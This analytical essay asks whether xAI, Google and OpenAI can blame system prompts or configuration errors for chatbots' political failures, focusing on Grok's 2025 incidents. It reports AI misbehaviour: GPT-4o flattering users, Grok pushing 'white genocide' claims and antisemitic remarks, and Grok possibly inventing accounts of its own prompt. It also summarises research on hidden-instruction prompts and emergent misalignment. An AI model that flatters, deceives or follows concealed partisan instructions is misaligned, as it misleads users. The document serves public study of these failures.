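# Whether a System Prompt or Configuration Error Clears an AI Developer of Blame for Its Values

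## What companies say when a chatbot fails politically, and what is in dispute

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered questions about a baseball salary and a streaming service's name with remarks on a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an edit to Grok's instructions by somebody who had bypassed its review process. xAI also said that the change had violated its "core values", thereby claiming that the replies ran against those values rather than reporting only a technical fault.

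A *configuration explanation* is a developer's claim that a faulty, unauthorized or outdated setting caused a failure. *Configuration* covers everything that surrounds a trained model in use: standing instructions, filters, search sources, and the code that connects them. Google gave a related explanation in 2024, after the image generator in its Gemini chatbot drew Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. Critics of both companies replied that somebody chooses the settings. The two sides disagree about what a configuration explanation, if true, proves about the people who run the company.

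### How an answer comes about

*Training* sets the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that turns input text into output text. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this. Developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then have it write answers and score them. The scoring adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and somebody has to decide how much weight each signal gets. Normally only the developer's research staff can change this layer, and they do so infrequently. OpenAI made five major updates in about a year to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

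A *system prompt* is text, usually in ordinary prose, that the developer or operator writes and the model receives before the user's message. It shapes every answer. The Grok 4 prompt, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), included an instruction to search for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. Developers rank the system prompt above the user's message, so the model should follow the system prompt when the two conflict, though it doesn't always.

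Anyone with the right access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces edits to one of Grok's prompts over one week in July 2025. On July 9, xAI deleted a line that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It added a similar line on July 12, and on July 15 it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. These edits are public because xAI, unlike most developers, publishes its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the company now appears as SpaceXAI.

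More than one company may write the instructions. A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually reaches it through an *API*, an interface for programmers, and can add its own prompt to the developer's. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each party tends to see only the instructions it wrote, and that sometimes nobody is well placed to know all of them. A business at the end of such a chain can truthfully say it didn't know what the others wrote. xAI can't say that about Grok on X, because it both trains the model and controls the prompt.

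Many chatbots also fetch posts or web pages while composing an answer. The developer decides when and where the model searches, but other people write the material it finds and can change it at any time. In July 2025 xAI described two cases in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The fault appeared in retrieval, and xAI fixed it by editing the prompt.

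Filters are separate programs that block some requests outright. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a technical summary of the model, describes filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. None of these topics is political, so Grok's conduct on politics depends on the other layers. xAI controls the filters too. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains that they are trained on a mix of artificial and real requests, so building a new filter presumably takes longer than adding a sentence to a prompt.

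The user's message comes last, and it is the only part that the person at the keyboard controls.

The difference in speed was clear in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT‑4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it edited the system prompt late that night. Restoring the previous model, which it began on Monday, took around 24 hours, even though OpenAI already had that version. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Training text changes slowly, fine-tuning somewhat faster, and system prompts as fast as their owners like.

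Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a given answer came from the model, the system prompt or a filter, so when a company blames a particular setting, the public is usually taking its word for it. The API helps a little, since it often leaves out the consumer product's prompt and filters, but it doesn't expose a bare model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says that xAI put a fixed safety text in front of every API request to that model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the opening question, while Grok 4.3 gave an answer to 34 percent of strongly liberal users at that stage. The paper concludes that its data show a change in behaviour, "not why", and nobody can rerun the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer open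 to queries.

### The argument from accident and the argument from choice

The case for clearing the developer, which can go by the name of the *argument from accident*, runs like this:

1. The output came from a setting.
2. Nobody in authority at the company chose that setting or foresaw its effect.
3. So the output shows nothing about the developer's values.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, argued roughly this in February 2025, after users found that Grok's prompt told it to disregard sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In a post Willison quotes, he said a critic was "over-indexing on an employee pushing a change to the prompt" that the employee thought would help.

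The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises without a third, that a company's values show only in what people in authority choose or foresee. Critics deny this premise, and companies rarely argue for it.

Premise 1 also supports the argument less than it seems to. Whether a failure came from a setting is independent of whether it was an accident, though people infer one from the other. OpenAI's flattering model was an accident, and it came out of training. A system prompt is among the most deliberate parts of a chatbot, since a person has to write it in plain words, and Murray-Rust and colleagues call it the layer that looks most like a statement of position. In its model card for Grok 4, xAI names instructions in the system prompt as its "primary safeguard" against a group of bad tendencies that includes political bias. A company that relies on the prompt to keep its chatbot even-handed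 can't treat the prompt as a peripheral detail when the chatbot turns out to be biased. The argument therefore depends entirely on premise 2, which concerns who chose the text and what they knew.

The opposing case, the *argument from choice*, starts further back:

1. A company chooses its settings, and also who may edit them, which tests it runs and when it releases a product.
2. Choices of that kind show what the company puts first.
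3. So a failure that results from them is evidence about its values.

Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, applied this reasoning to both Grok and Gemini, writing that the outputs of such systems reflect the "values, incentives, and editorial judgments" of the people who make them. Musk had used a cruder form of it against Google in 2024, when, as DiResta recalls, he said that the Gemini images had made the company's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming clear to all". About fifteen months later, his own company was arguing that Grok's outputs were an accident. The reversal is awkward for Musk, but it doesn't show which argument is right. Anyone who accepts either argument for one company has to accept it for the other.

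The argument from choice is easy to overstate. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* concluded from the May episode that chatbots "ultimately" express "what their creators tell them to". The same article notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk on immigration, transgender issues and other subjects. If every output expressed the owner's wishes, so would the answers that contradicted him. The argument as set out above is only that a failure is evidence, which can be weak.

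The argument's first premise also has a weakness, because companies leave some things undone without ever having considered them. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process in April 2025. Someone may have considered such a test and decided it wasn't worth adding, or the idea may never have reached the people who decide on releases. OpenAI says only that it had research under way on related problems that had not yet become part of the process. An observer can learn much more about a company's priorities from a test that someone proposed and rejected than from one that nobody thought of.

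### What "values" means in each argument

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "values", which the two camps use for different things.

A company's *aims* are what the people who direct it want the chatbot to say or avoid saying. xAI was talking about its aims when it said that the May edit violated its core values. A chatbot's output can depart far from those aims. During the flattery episode, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published specification for its models had an entire section against flattery.

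A company's *priorities* are the aims it will spend time and money on, and accept delays for, when its aims conflict. OpenAI's candid account of the same launch gives an example. Some of its expert testers had reported that the new model felt slightly off, while a trial with a small number of users had gone well. OpenAI released the model and later called this "the wrong call". The decision shows that OpenAI gave more weight on that occasion to trial users' approval than to experts' unease, though nothing suggests that anyone there wanted a chatbot that flatters people.

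*Tolerance* concerns the failures that a company accepts, leaves in place or corrects slowly. In February 2025 xAI blamed an employee's unapproved edit, and in May it blamed another unapproved edit. The second edit bears on tolerance even if nobody in charge wanted either change, because the company had known since February that such an edit could reach users.

The argument from accident is strongest on the question of a company's aims. If a junior employee really did write the offending line alone, the line is poor evidence of what the directors wanted Grok to say. But the argument reveals little about the company's priorities or what it would tolerate, because it doesn't explain why one person could make the change or how long the line would have stayed up without a public outcry. The argument from choice can support conclusions about how much a company cared to prevent a failure, but it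 is weaker when used to infer the company's political beliefs from a botched product, as Musk did with Google.

Both camps can be right about the same incident. xAI's leaders may have been dismayed by the chatbot's replies about South Africa, and may also have cared too little about who could edit the system prompt.

### Causing a failure, deserving blame for it, and revealing something by it

"It was a configuration error" can serve as a reply to at least three questions, and it answers them unequally well.

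In the plain sense of "cause", the company nearly always caused the failure, because its model produced the words under a prompt that its systems delivered. A company that blames its configuration concedes this and adds detail about how the failure happened.

Whether the company is to blame depends on whether it took the care people could reasonably expect of it. *Negligence* means failing to take that care without intending the harm, and for most purposes it is enough for blame. The company's explanation is little help in judging this without facts about access, review and testing.

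How much a failure reveals about a firm's values can differ from how much blame the firm deserves. Suppose a firm requires two people to approve every prompt change, and an insider forges the second approval. The firm's product caused the failure, but the firm deserves little blame, and an observer learns almost nothing about its values. Now suppose a firm publishes a partisan system prompt and the chatbot follows it. Nothing has failed, and anyone can see the firm's aims. Whether the firm deserves blame for those aims is a question about politics and honesty, which an engineering report can't help answer.

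The phrase "not to blame for its values" combines the last two questions. A company can deserve blame for a failure that reveals little about its priorities, and it can reveal a good deal about them without deserving blame.

Developers have denied in three main ways that anyone in authority chose the setting or foresaw its effect:

- Unauthorized change: an employee edited the prompt without permission (xAI on Grok, February and May 2025).
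- Returned old instructions: text that the company had discarded came back into use by accident (xAI on Grok, July 2025).
- Overshooting correction: the company did choose the goal, such as avoiding stereotypes, but did not foresee how far the setting would carry it (Google on Gemini, February 2024).

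## How far a change of configuration can alter a chatbot's politics

A developer who blames a setting for a chatbot's political failure is first making a technical claim, that the model would not have failed this way without the setting. Testers can check this by changing the setting on the same model, or by trying the same setting on different models. Journalists and researchers have tried both, though seldom on the same product, and their results only partly support the claim.

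### Replaying Grok's old prompts

The New York Times came close to the first comparison in 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under different system prompts that xAI had used at various points. This let them compare the prompts on demand, without relying on whatever answers users had saved.

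Some of Grok's answers changed considerably. Under the May 16 prompt, it declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". In June, it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the July 6 prompt, which asked for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok linked the left with more violent incidents.

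By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers on 41 questions to the right, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that the gap between subjects widened over the period. It also reports that an update xAI made just after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July pushed the answers well to the left until xAI reversed it days later.

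Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke", so he is unlikely to have wanted it to move left on abortion. People who write a prompt learn its effects only afterwards, which makes an unforeseen effect more believable and so helps the argument from accident a little. This point helps much less where the answers moved in a direction Musk had publicly asked for. WUSF (2025), a public radio station, reports that Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, which matches his own view.

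"Unprompted Grok", a version that xAI offers to businesses without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, roughly like those of ChatGPT or Gemini. So most of the slant in the public product probably came from the prompt. The Decoder concludes that the slant was a deliberate editorial choice, which is fair for a phrase like "politically incorrect". But the test can't measure the effect of live search results, filters, or any instructions the reporters didn't have.

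### One added sentence

*Don't Change My View* reports a more controlled experiment on how little text is enough to change a model's answers. The researchers asked a model five open questions several times under a neutral system prompt, then repeated them after adding text that gave the model a political or religious outlook. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each batch of answers, and measured how similar the two averages were. It then shuffled answers between the batches many times and counted how often the shuffled batches differed at least as much as the real ones. If this happened in fewer than 5 percent of shuffles, the test reported that the prompt had changed.

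In the political version, the added text made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and instructed it not to say so. The questions covered inequality, schools, national identity and similar matters, and none mentioned the theory. The test still detected all 62 altered prompts with OpenAI's GPT‑4o and 61 of 62 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also rewrote parts of Grok 4's real prompt, which is far longer, to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test flagged all 37 comparisons involving the altered version, with no false alarms on the other 13.

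These detection rates are weaker evidence about politics than they look, because the test registers that answers have changed but doesn't measure how far or in which direction. According to the paper, even a typing error in a prompt can set it off. An example in the paper's appendix is more informative. Asked about abortion under a neutral prompt, a model listed points of agreement and dispute. When the prompt also described the model as a respected member of a conservative Christian community who never mentions their faith, it argued for protecting unborn children and making abortion rare. A user who saw only the second answer could not have known that two or three added sentences had produced it.

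### Why a short instruction reaches so many subjects

The prompts xAI gave Grok in July 2025 changed its answers on subjects they never named. The phrase "politically incorrect", for instance, does not mention gender or taxation. According to The Decoder, Grok said on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, after xAI had told it not to trust mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff".

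A common explanation is that the model infers a character from the instruction. It was trained on text by many kinds of writers, whose opinions, tone and choice of sources tend to go together, so an instruction that describes one trait is a clue to the others. The model then writes as somebody with that trait would, including on subjects the instruction doesn't mention.

The best-known evidence for something like this comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their experiments. They trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to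 code. It did so in 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions and in 6 percent of its answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley's group presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the difference seems to lie in what it implied about the person writing it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account of the mechanism, in which a model acquires internal features that correspond to bad characters during its initial general training, and later narrow training strengthens them. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

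All of this concerns training, so it supports the case about prompts only by analogy. Nadaf's own experiment provides somewhat more direct evidence. He took a response written under a neutral prompt and ran it through an unaltered model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Much the same difference appeared across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf artificially added it to the unaltered model's activity, up to 45.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. This links the effect of a prompt to the effect of training, but only in a single mid-sized model.

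Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the comparison between misaligned models and characters has gone too far. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models given a system prompt telling them to act evil, and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. The trained models' answers became less harmful as the questions became less like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.745 between harm and distance from that data. Under the evil prompt, the average correlation was close to zero, though the answers were more harmful overall, at about 50 points against 28 for the trained models. They conclude that the training does not simply install a general evil character.

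Their objection weakens the theory of what training does more than it weakens the explanation of prompts. The prompt "act evil" gives the model a character directly, so one would expect wide effects. "Politically incorrect" falls somewhere between that and faulty code, since it hints at a character without describing one. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to ordinary use. With no retraining, the effect of a handful of bad examples in the conversation spread to unrelated answers strongly in one Gemini model, less in Grok 4.1 and not at all in several others.

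### The same prompt on a different model

That last result points to the second comparison, which keeps the prompts the same and changes the model. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Political Plasticity*. They wrote system prompts telling a model to answer from a left-wing or a right-wing position, then asked it 200 yes-or-no questions on economic and personal freedom. If prompts reliably set a model's politics, every model should have given clearly different answers under the two instructions.

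Most of the models hardly shifted, including GPT‑4.1, a large commercial model. OpenAI's GPT‑5 mini and GPT‑5 nano moved clearly, and so did Gemma 2, a small model from Google. Spelling out positions in the system prompt on nine subjects, from immigration to gun control, changed little. Worked examples in the user's message had more effect than either kind of system prompt, and the effect grew with the number of examples. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most of the models shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended. Only the Gemma and GPT‑5 models behaved consistently. Some of the political movement recorded in such tests may therefore come from the wording of the question. The researchers didn't test Grok, and a one-word answer is a poor guide to how a prompt would change a paragraph posted on X.

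Other studies find bigger effects. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models descriptions of imaginary people to adopt, which changed the measured politics of every model. Larger models showed a broader range of positions. Cues towards the authoritarian right moved all the models as intended, while cues towards the libertarian left had mixed results. If that holds for commercial chatbots, two companies could write equally partisan prompts for opposite sides and get failures of very different size. Anyone who judged the companies by their chatbots' output would then judge them unequally for the same conduct.

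Some of a chatbot's political positions barely change with prompting. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues using five prompting strategies. In 118 of the 216 combinations of issue and model, the stance stayed the same under all five strategies. Changing the language of the prompt had the most effect, which suggests that on some issues the lean comes from a model's pretraining data.

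Grok showed a political fault when it looked up what Musk had said, though no instruction told it to. Besides editing the prompt, xAI announced "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). The developer itself therefore traced part of this problem to training.

### One claim, rated by API and on the web

Outsiders can't change a live product's prompt or model at will, so they can only ask it the same thing repeatedly and watch the answers. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina did this with four families of models: Grok, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. They asked each to rate three statements for scientific reliability with a single number from 0 to 100.

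Two of the statements were controls. One was the textbook account of natural selection, and the other was the claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built by exercise. The third drew on Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist writer whose ideas mainstream evolutionary biologists reject. It moved from accepted ideas about altruism among relatives to the claim that migration and mixing erode a population's "genetic continuity", and that evolution therefore favours institutions that keep populations distinct.

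The researchers ran the statements in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026, covering more than 25 model versions. They repeated each statement 20 to 30 times through the API, using the setting that makes answers least random. They also entered the statements by hand on the companies' public websites, which few studies of this kind do. Every model rated both controls correctly, so ignorance of basic biology can't explain the scores for the third statement. Grok's average scores for it were as follows.

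| Version and round | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, October 27 to November 3, 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4, November 8 to 11, 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November 23 to 24, 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 14 to 15, 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first round, Grok's web answers scored from 10 to 92. Within two weeks they had settled between 70 and 75, while the API score hadn't moved. So something had changed in the consumer product but not in the model behind the API. On November 7, between the two rounds, Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues found no official account of the change and say they don't know why it happened.

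A new prompt is one possible explanation. Another is that xAI may have started sending web questions to a different model, which they mention only as a general possibility but which also fits their figures. The new web scores almost match the API scores later that month for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast (70.0 and 74.8), the versions that power the default Grok on X. If so, "a configuration change" would accurately describe what happened but would be a misleading explanation of the score, because the setting would have selected a model whose training produced the answer.

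Grok's web average of 5.5 in February more likely reflects a malfunction than a real rejection of the statement. Thirteen of the fifteen runs returned a bare 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42, so no run scored near the average. In one of those two, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0 in the same response. The versions of Grok that reason before answering gave no zeros on the web. Grok Thinking 4.1 averaged 19.0, with an explanation each time, and Grok Expert averaged 33.7. A real change in the model's position would more plausibly have produced consistently low scores, like those of several other models.

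xAI can less easily attribute the Fast models' API scores to the settings of its consumer product. In late November, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast gave the ethnonationalist statement 70 and 75 without the website's prompt. Their reasoning versions averaged 54.0 and 50.5. Every model from the other companies scored between 15 and 45 by API in that round, and the older Grok 3 and Grok 4 scored 30.0 and 24.2. The fixed safety text that xAI adds to the start of API requests to Grok 4 Fast seems unlikely to have caused such high scores.

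Other chatbots besides Grok also gave different answers depending on where they were used. GPT‑4.1 scored 34.7 by API and 12.6 on the web in the second round, while Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web in February, with 15.0 by API and 35.7 on the web. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 63.3 by API in the first round, not far below the Fast versions of Grok, and had dropped to 40.0 by late November. Anyone who treats Grok's 70 as a sign of xAI's values also has to explain Gemini's 63.3.

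Scarso and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's stance depends on how a company deploys it and is not a stable property of the model. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes further than their data. Through the API, Grok 4 stayed between 24 and 25 in all four rounds, and Grok 4.1 Fast stayed at about 75 in both rounds that included it, which looks like a stable difference between models. The study also relies on one contested statement that mixes accepted biology with rejected conclusions, so a score of 70 might include some credit for the accepted part.

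### When a company objects to a test by API

Developers also appeal to configuration when outsiders publish unflattering results. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reported on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the researchers had run part of the study through the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had separately checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

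The dispute was about accuracy rather than ideology, but the same objection can be raised against most research on chatbots' politics, and it is sound in principle. Figures from Scarso and colleagues show that the difference between API and web access can matter a great deal or hardly at all, even within one company. In February 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the ethnonationalist statement 15.0 by API and 17.0 on the web. Three months earlier Claude Opus 4.1 had given it a flat 25 by API but refused to rate it in all fifteen web runs, on the grounds that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility. A side-by-side comparison is therefore the right reply to Anthropic's point, but the nonprofit called its comparison internal, so outsiders cannot check it.

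A company that raises this objection has to count a faulty prompt as part of the product if it counts its safeguards as part of the product when they would improve a test result.

### Checking whether it was only the prompt

Changing a chatbot's configuration can shift its politics substantially, so a developer who blames a prompt could be right. But the same instructions can transform one model and barely affect another, so the claim that "it was only the prompt" needs testing in each case.

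The test has two parts. The first is to remove the suspect text and see whether the failure goes away, as the Times did in effect with Unprompted Grok. If it does, the failure depended on the prompt. The second is to give the same text to other companies' models. If they fail just as badly, the developer's own training probably contributed little. If they ignore the text or handle it sensibly, the prompt was only part of the cause, and the developer also has to explain why its model was so easily influenced. Both parts are needed to support a claim that the fault was independent of the underlying model, such as the one xAI made in July 2025.

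Both parts require the exact wording, which only the company can supply. *Don't Change My View* notes that the researchers could not include the altered prompt behind Grok's May 2025 remarks about South Africa in their experiments because xAI never released it.

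## When an employee is said to have changed the prompt without permission

A developer who can show that a prompt caused a failure still has to explain who wrote the prompt and on whose behalf. xAI has twice said, in February and May 2025, that someone changed Grok's prompt without permission. Nearly everything the public knows about either edit comes from xAI.

### February 2025: the sources on Musk and Trump

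xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within about a week a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its system prompt, which included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that Walls then got Grok to set the instruction aside, whereupon it swore at both men and told them they spread wild claims.

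Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He said the employee who added it hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). The employee had come from OpenAI and, he said, "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and "Elon was not involved at any point". He thought the episode showed the system working as it should.

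Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X: "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" Another user, Chet Long, replied that of course they couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. These two objections contradict each other. If De Kraker's suspicion was right, one employee could have done it, because xAI let staff change Grok's instructions without review even though Grok was a political talking point with millions of readers. If Long was right, somebody had approved the line and Babuschkin's account was false. Long gave no evidence, and he overlooked a third possibility, that xAI had a review process and the employee went around it, which is what xAI said three months later.

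### May 2025: South Africa

xAI put the second edit at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. For several hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" when people asked it about Medicaid cuts, a wrestling match or a picture of a dog. Users told it that it was off topic. It would apologise and then return to South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Then the replies stopped, and somebody deleted many of them. Platformer reports that xAI ignored journalists' questions for more than a day before it posted an explanation late on May 15.

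In that statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the edit had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had got round an existing review process. It promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could read and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
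- It would set up a team to respond, at any hour, to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Grok was posting antisemitic remarks within two months all the same.

The phrase "rogue employee" soon became associated with the incident, but it doesn't appear in xAI's statement. Gizmodo noted at the time that xAI strongly implied an insider was responsible without writing that an employee had made the change. CNN nevertheless attributed the phrase to the company, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) also said an employee made the edit. Grok did use the phrase when joking with users about its own misbehaviour. But a chatbot has no memory of who edited its prompt and can only repeat or invent an account, so its replies aren't evidence of who did it. xAI's promise to stop employees from doing it again is a better reason to think an employee was responsible.

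Grok's replies also caused confusion about a more serious incident. On May 15, one of them cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust and suggested that the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that when a user asked about this the next day, Grok's reply attributed it to an unauthorized change on May 14 that had made it question "mainstream narratives". Many people took this as xAI's explanation, but The Decoder noted on May 19 that xAI had not clarified whether the change and the Holocaust reply were connected.

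The edit behind Grok's South African replies could plausibly have caused its Holocaust answer too. Grok had shown the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it claimed was the altered prompt, which included a general instruction to distrust mainstream accounts. Such an instruction could easily affect answers about the Holocaust as well as South Africa, though Grok may have made the text up. But the South African replies stopped within hours on May 14, which suggests that xAI had removed the edit before Grok gave the Holocaust answer a day later. xAI gave the time of the edit but not of its removal, so outsiders can't tell whether the edit was still in force then.

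xAI left out a good deal more. In February it disclosed the culprit's previous employer, a rival that Musk was feuding with, and almost nothing that would help anyone check the story. In May it disclosed neither a name nor a motive. Engadget observed that it also didn't say what had happened to the personnel involved. VentureBeat couldn't tell whether the May edit was a political stunt, a disgruntled employee's protest or an experiment gone wrong. Those possibilities have very different implications for what xAI's leaders wanted Grok to say.

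### What would have to be true

Blaming an employee clears the company's aims if four things are true:

1. The person acted alone.
2. The person broke a rule that the company enforced.
3. The person had reasons that the company doesn't share.
4. Nobody senior encouraged the change.

The employee's motive and any encouragement the employee received are the most direct evidence of the company's aims. A salesman who forges a customer's signature to close a deal breaks his firm's rules, but he does it to get something the firm wants. Whether he acted alone, and whether anyone took the rule seriously, mostly affects how believable it is that his managers knew nothing.

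**Acting alone.** This claim is the easiest of the four to believe, because either edit could have been a few lines of text that one person can write in a minute. But there is little evidence for it. Babuschkin said the February employee hadn't asked for confirmation, which rules out approval, but colleagues may still have known. In May, xAI didn't say how many people took part, and getting around a review might take one person with broad access or two people working together.

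In February, Babuschkin said he wished the employee had "talked to me or asked for confirmation" before making the change. If the employee had broken a firm rule, Babuschkin would more likely have mentioned it. By May, xAI was referring to an "existing" review process. The company may have introduced the process after the February embarrassment, or it may have had the process all along and seen it fail twice, but either way somebody could get around it.

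A rule can still be real if people are able to break it. Most workplaces rely on the threat of discipline more than on technical locks, and firing an employee for bypassing a review is a way of enforcing the rule, so it matters that xAI has said nothing about consequences. In a July 2025 letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office posted as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, US lawmakers asked which tests xAI ran before updating Grok and whether it had followed a different process on May 14.

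Babuschkin said that the February employee thought the change would help. A week earlier, users had shared screenshots of Grok saying that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it, as any developer would have. Grok had also told some users that Musk "spreads lies". A new recruit could easily have concluded that making Grok kinder to the two men was part of the job.

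Babuschkin's remark about culture suggests that xAI rejected what the recruit did, but it's an odd explanation. Musk had been accusing OpenAI of building "woke AI", and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff habitually protected him or Trump. Babuschkin may have meant that OpenAI's engineers are too quick to suppress awkward answers. If so, he was objecting to the recruit's method, and xAI might still have welcomed the same result if it had been achieved another way.

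xAI offered no motive for the May edit. It said the change violated its core values, yet Musk, the company's owner, often shares claims that white South Africans suffer disproportionate violence and discrimination, and Platformer counted several such posts from him on the day after the incident. The person who made the edit may have agreed with Musk and wanted Grok to take these claims seriously, or may have wanted to make him look ridiculous. Grok's replies were so crude that they could fit either motive. Musk also wasn't the only person thinking about the subject, since the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees, which was widely reported.

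**No encouragement from superiors.** Babuschkin's February denial covered only Musk. The May statement contained no similar denial, and Musk had not commented when Platformer published its story. Rolling Stone journalist Marlow Stern asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee, and Grok replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok couldn't know whether he was, but the point is reasonable, because an owner can order a new prompt openly.

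This point is weaker than it seems, though. If an order goes through review, the reviewers know about it, and the people best able to skip review are those whom reviewers don't dare refuse. Employees can also be encouraged without being given an order. Anyone at xAI could read on X what Musk thought about South Africa and about the media outlets that criticise him. None of this is evidence that Musk asked for either edit, and reporting on the two incidents has produced no public evidence that he did.

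### The evidence for xAI and against it

xAI reversed both edits quickly, in February as soon as users complained, by Babuschkin's account, and in May apparently within hours. This shows that the company didn't want the text in place once the public had noticed it. A company that regretted only being caught would have acted just as fast, so speed doesn't reveal much about what anyone wanted beforehand.

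The openness of the prompts is better evidence in xAI's favor, because it concerns the company's conduct before anyone complained. Users found the February instruction because they could read the prompt. "Open" probably meant only that Grok would reveal its prompt to people who asked, since xAI didn't begin publishing prompts on GitHub until May. Even so, someone senior who wanted to secretly shield Musk would have been foolish to use a plain English sentence that any user could extract.

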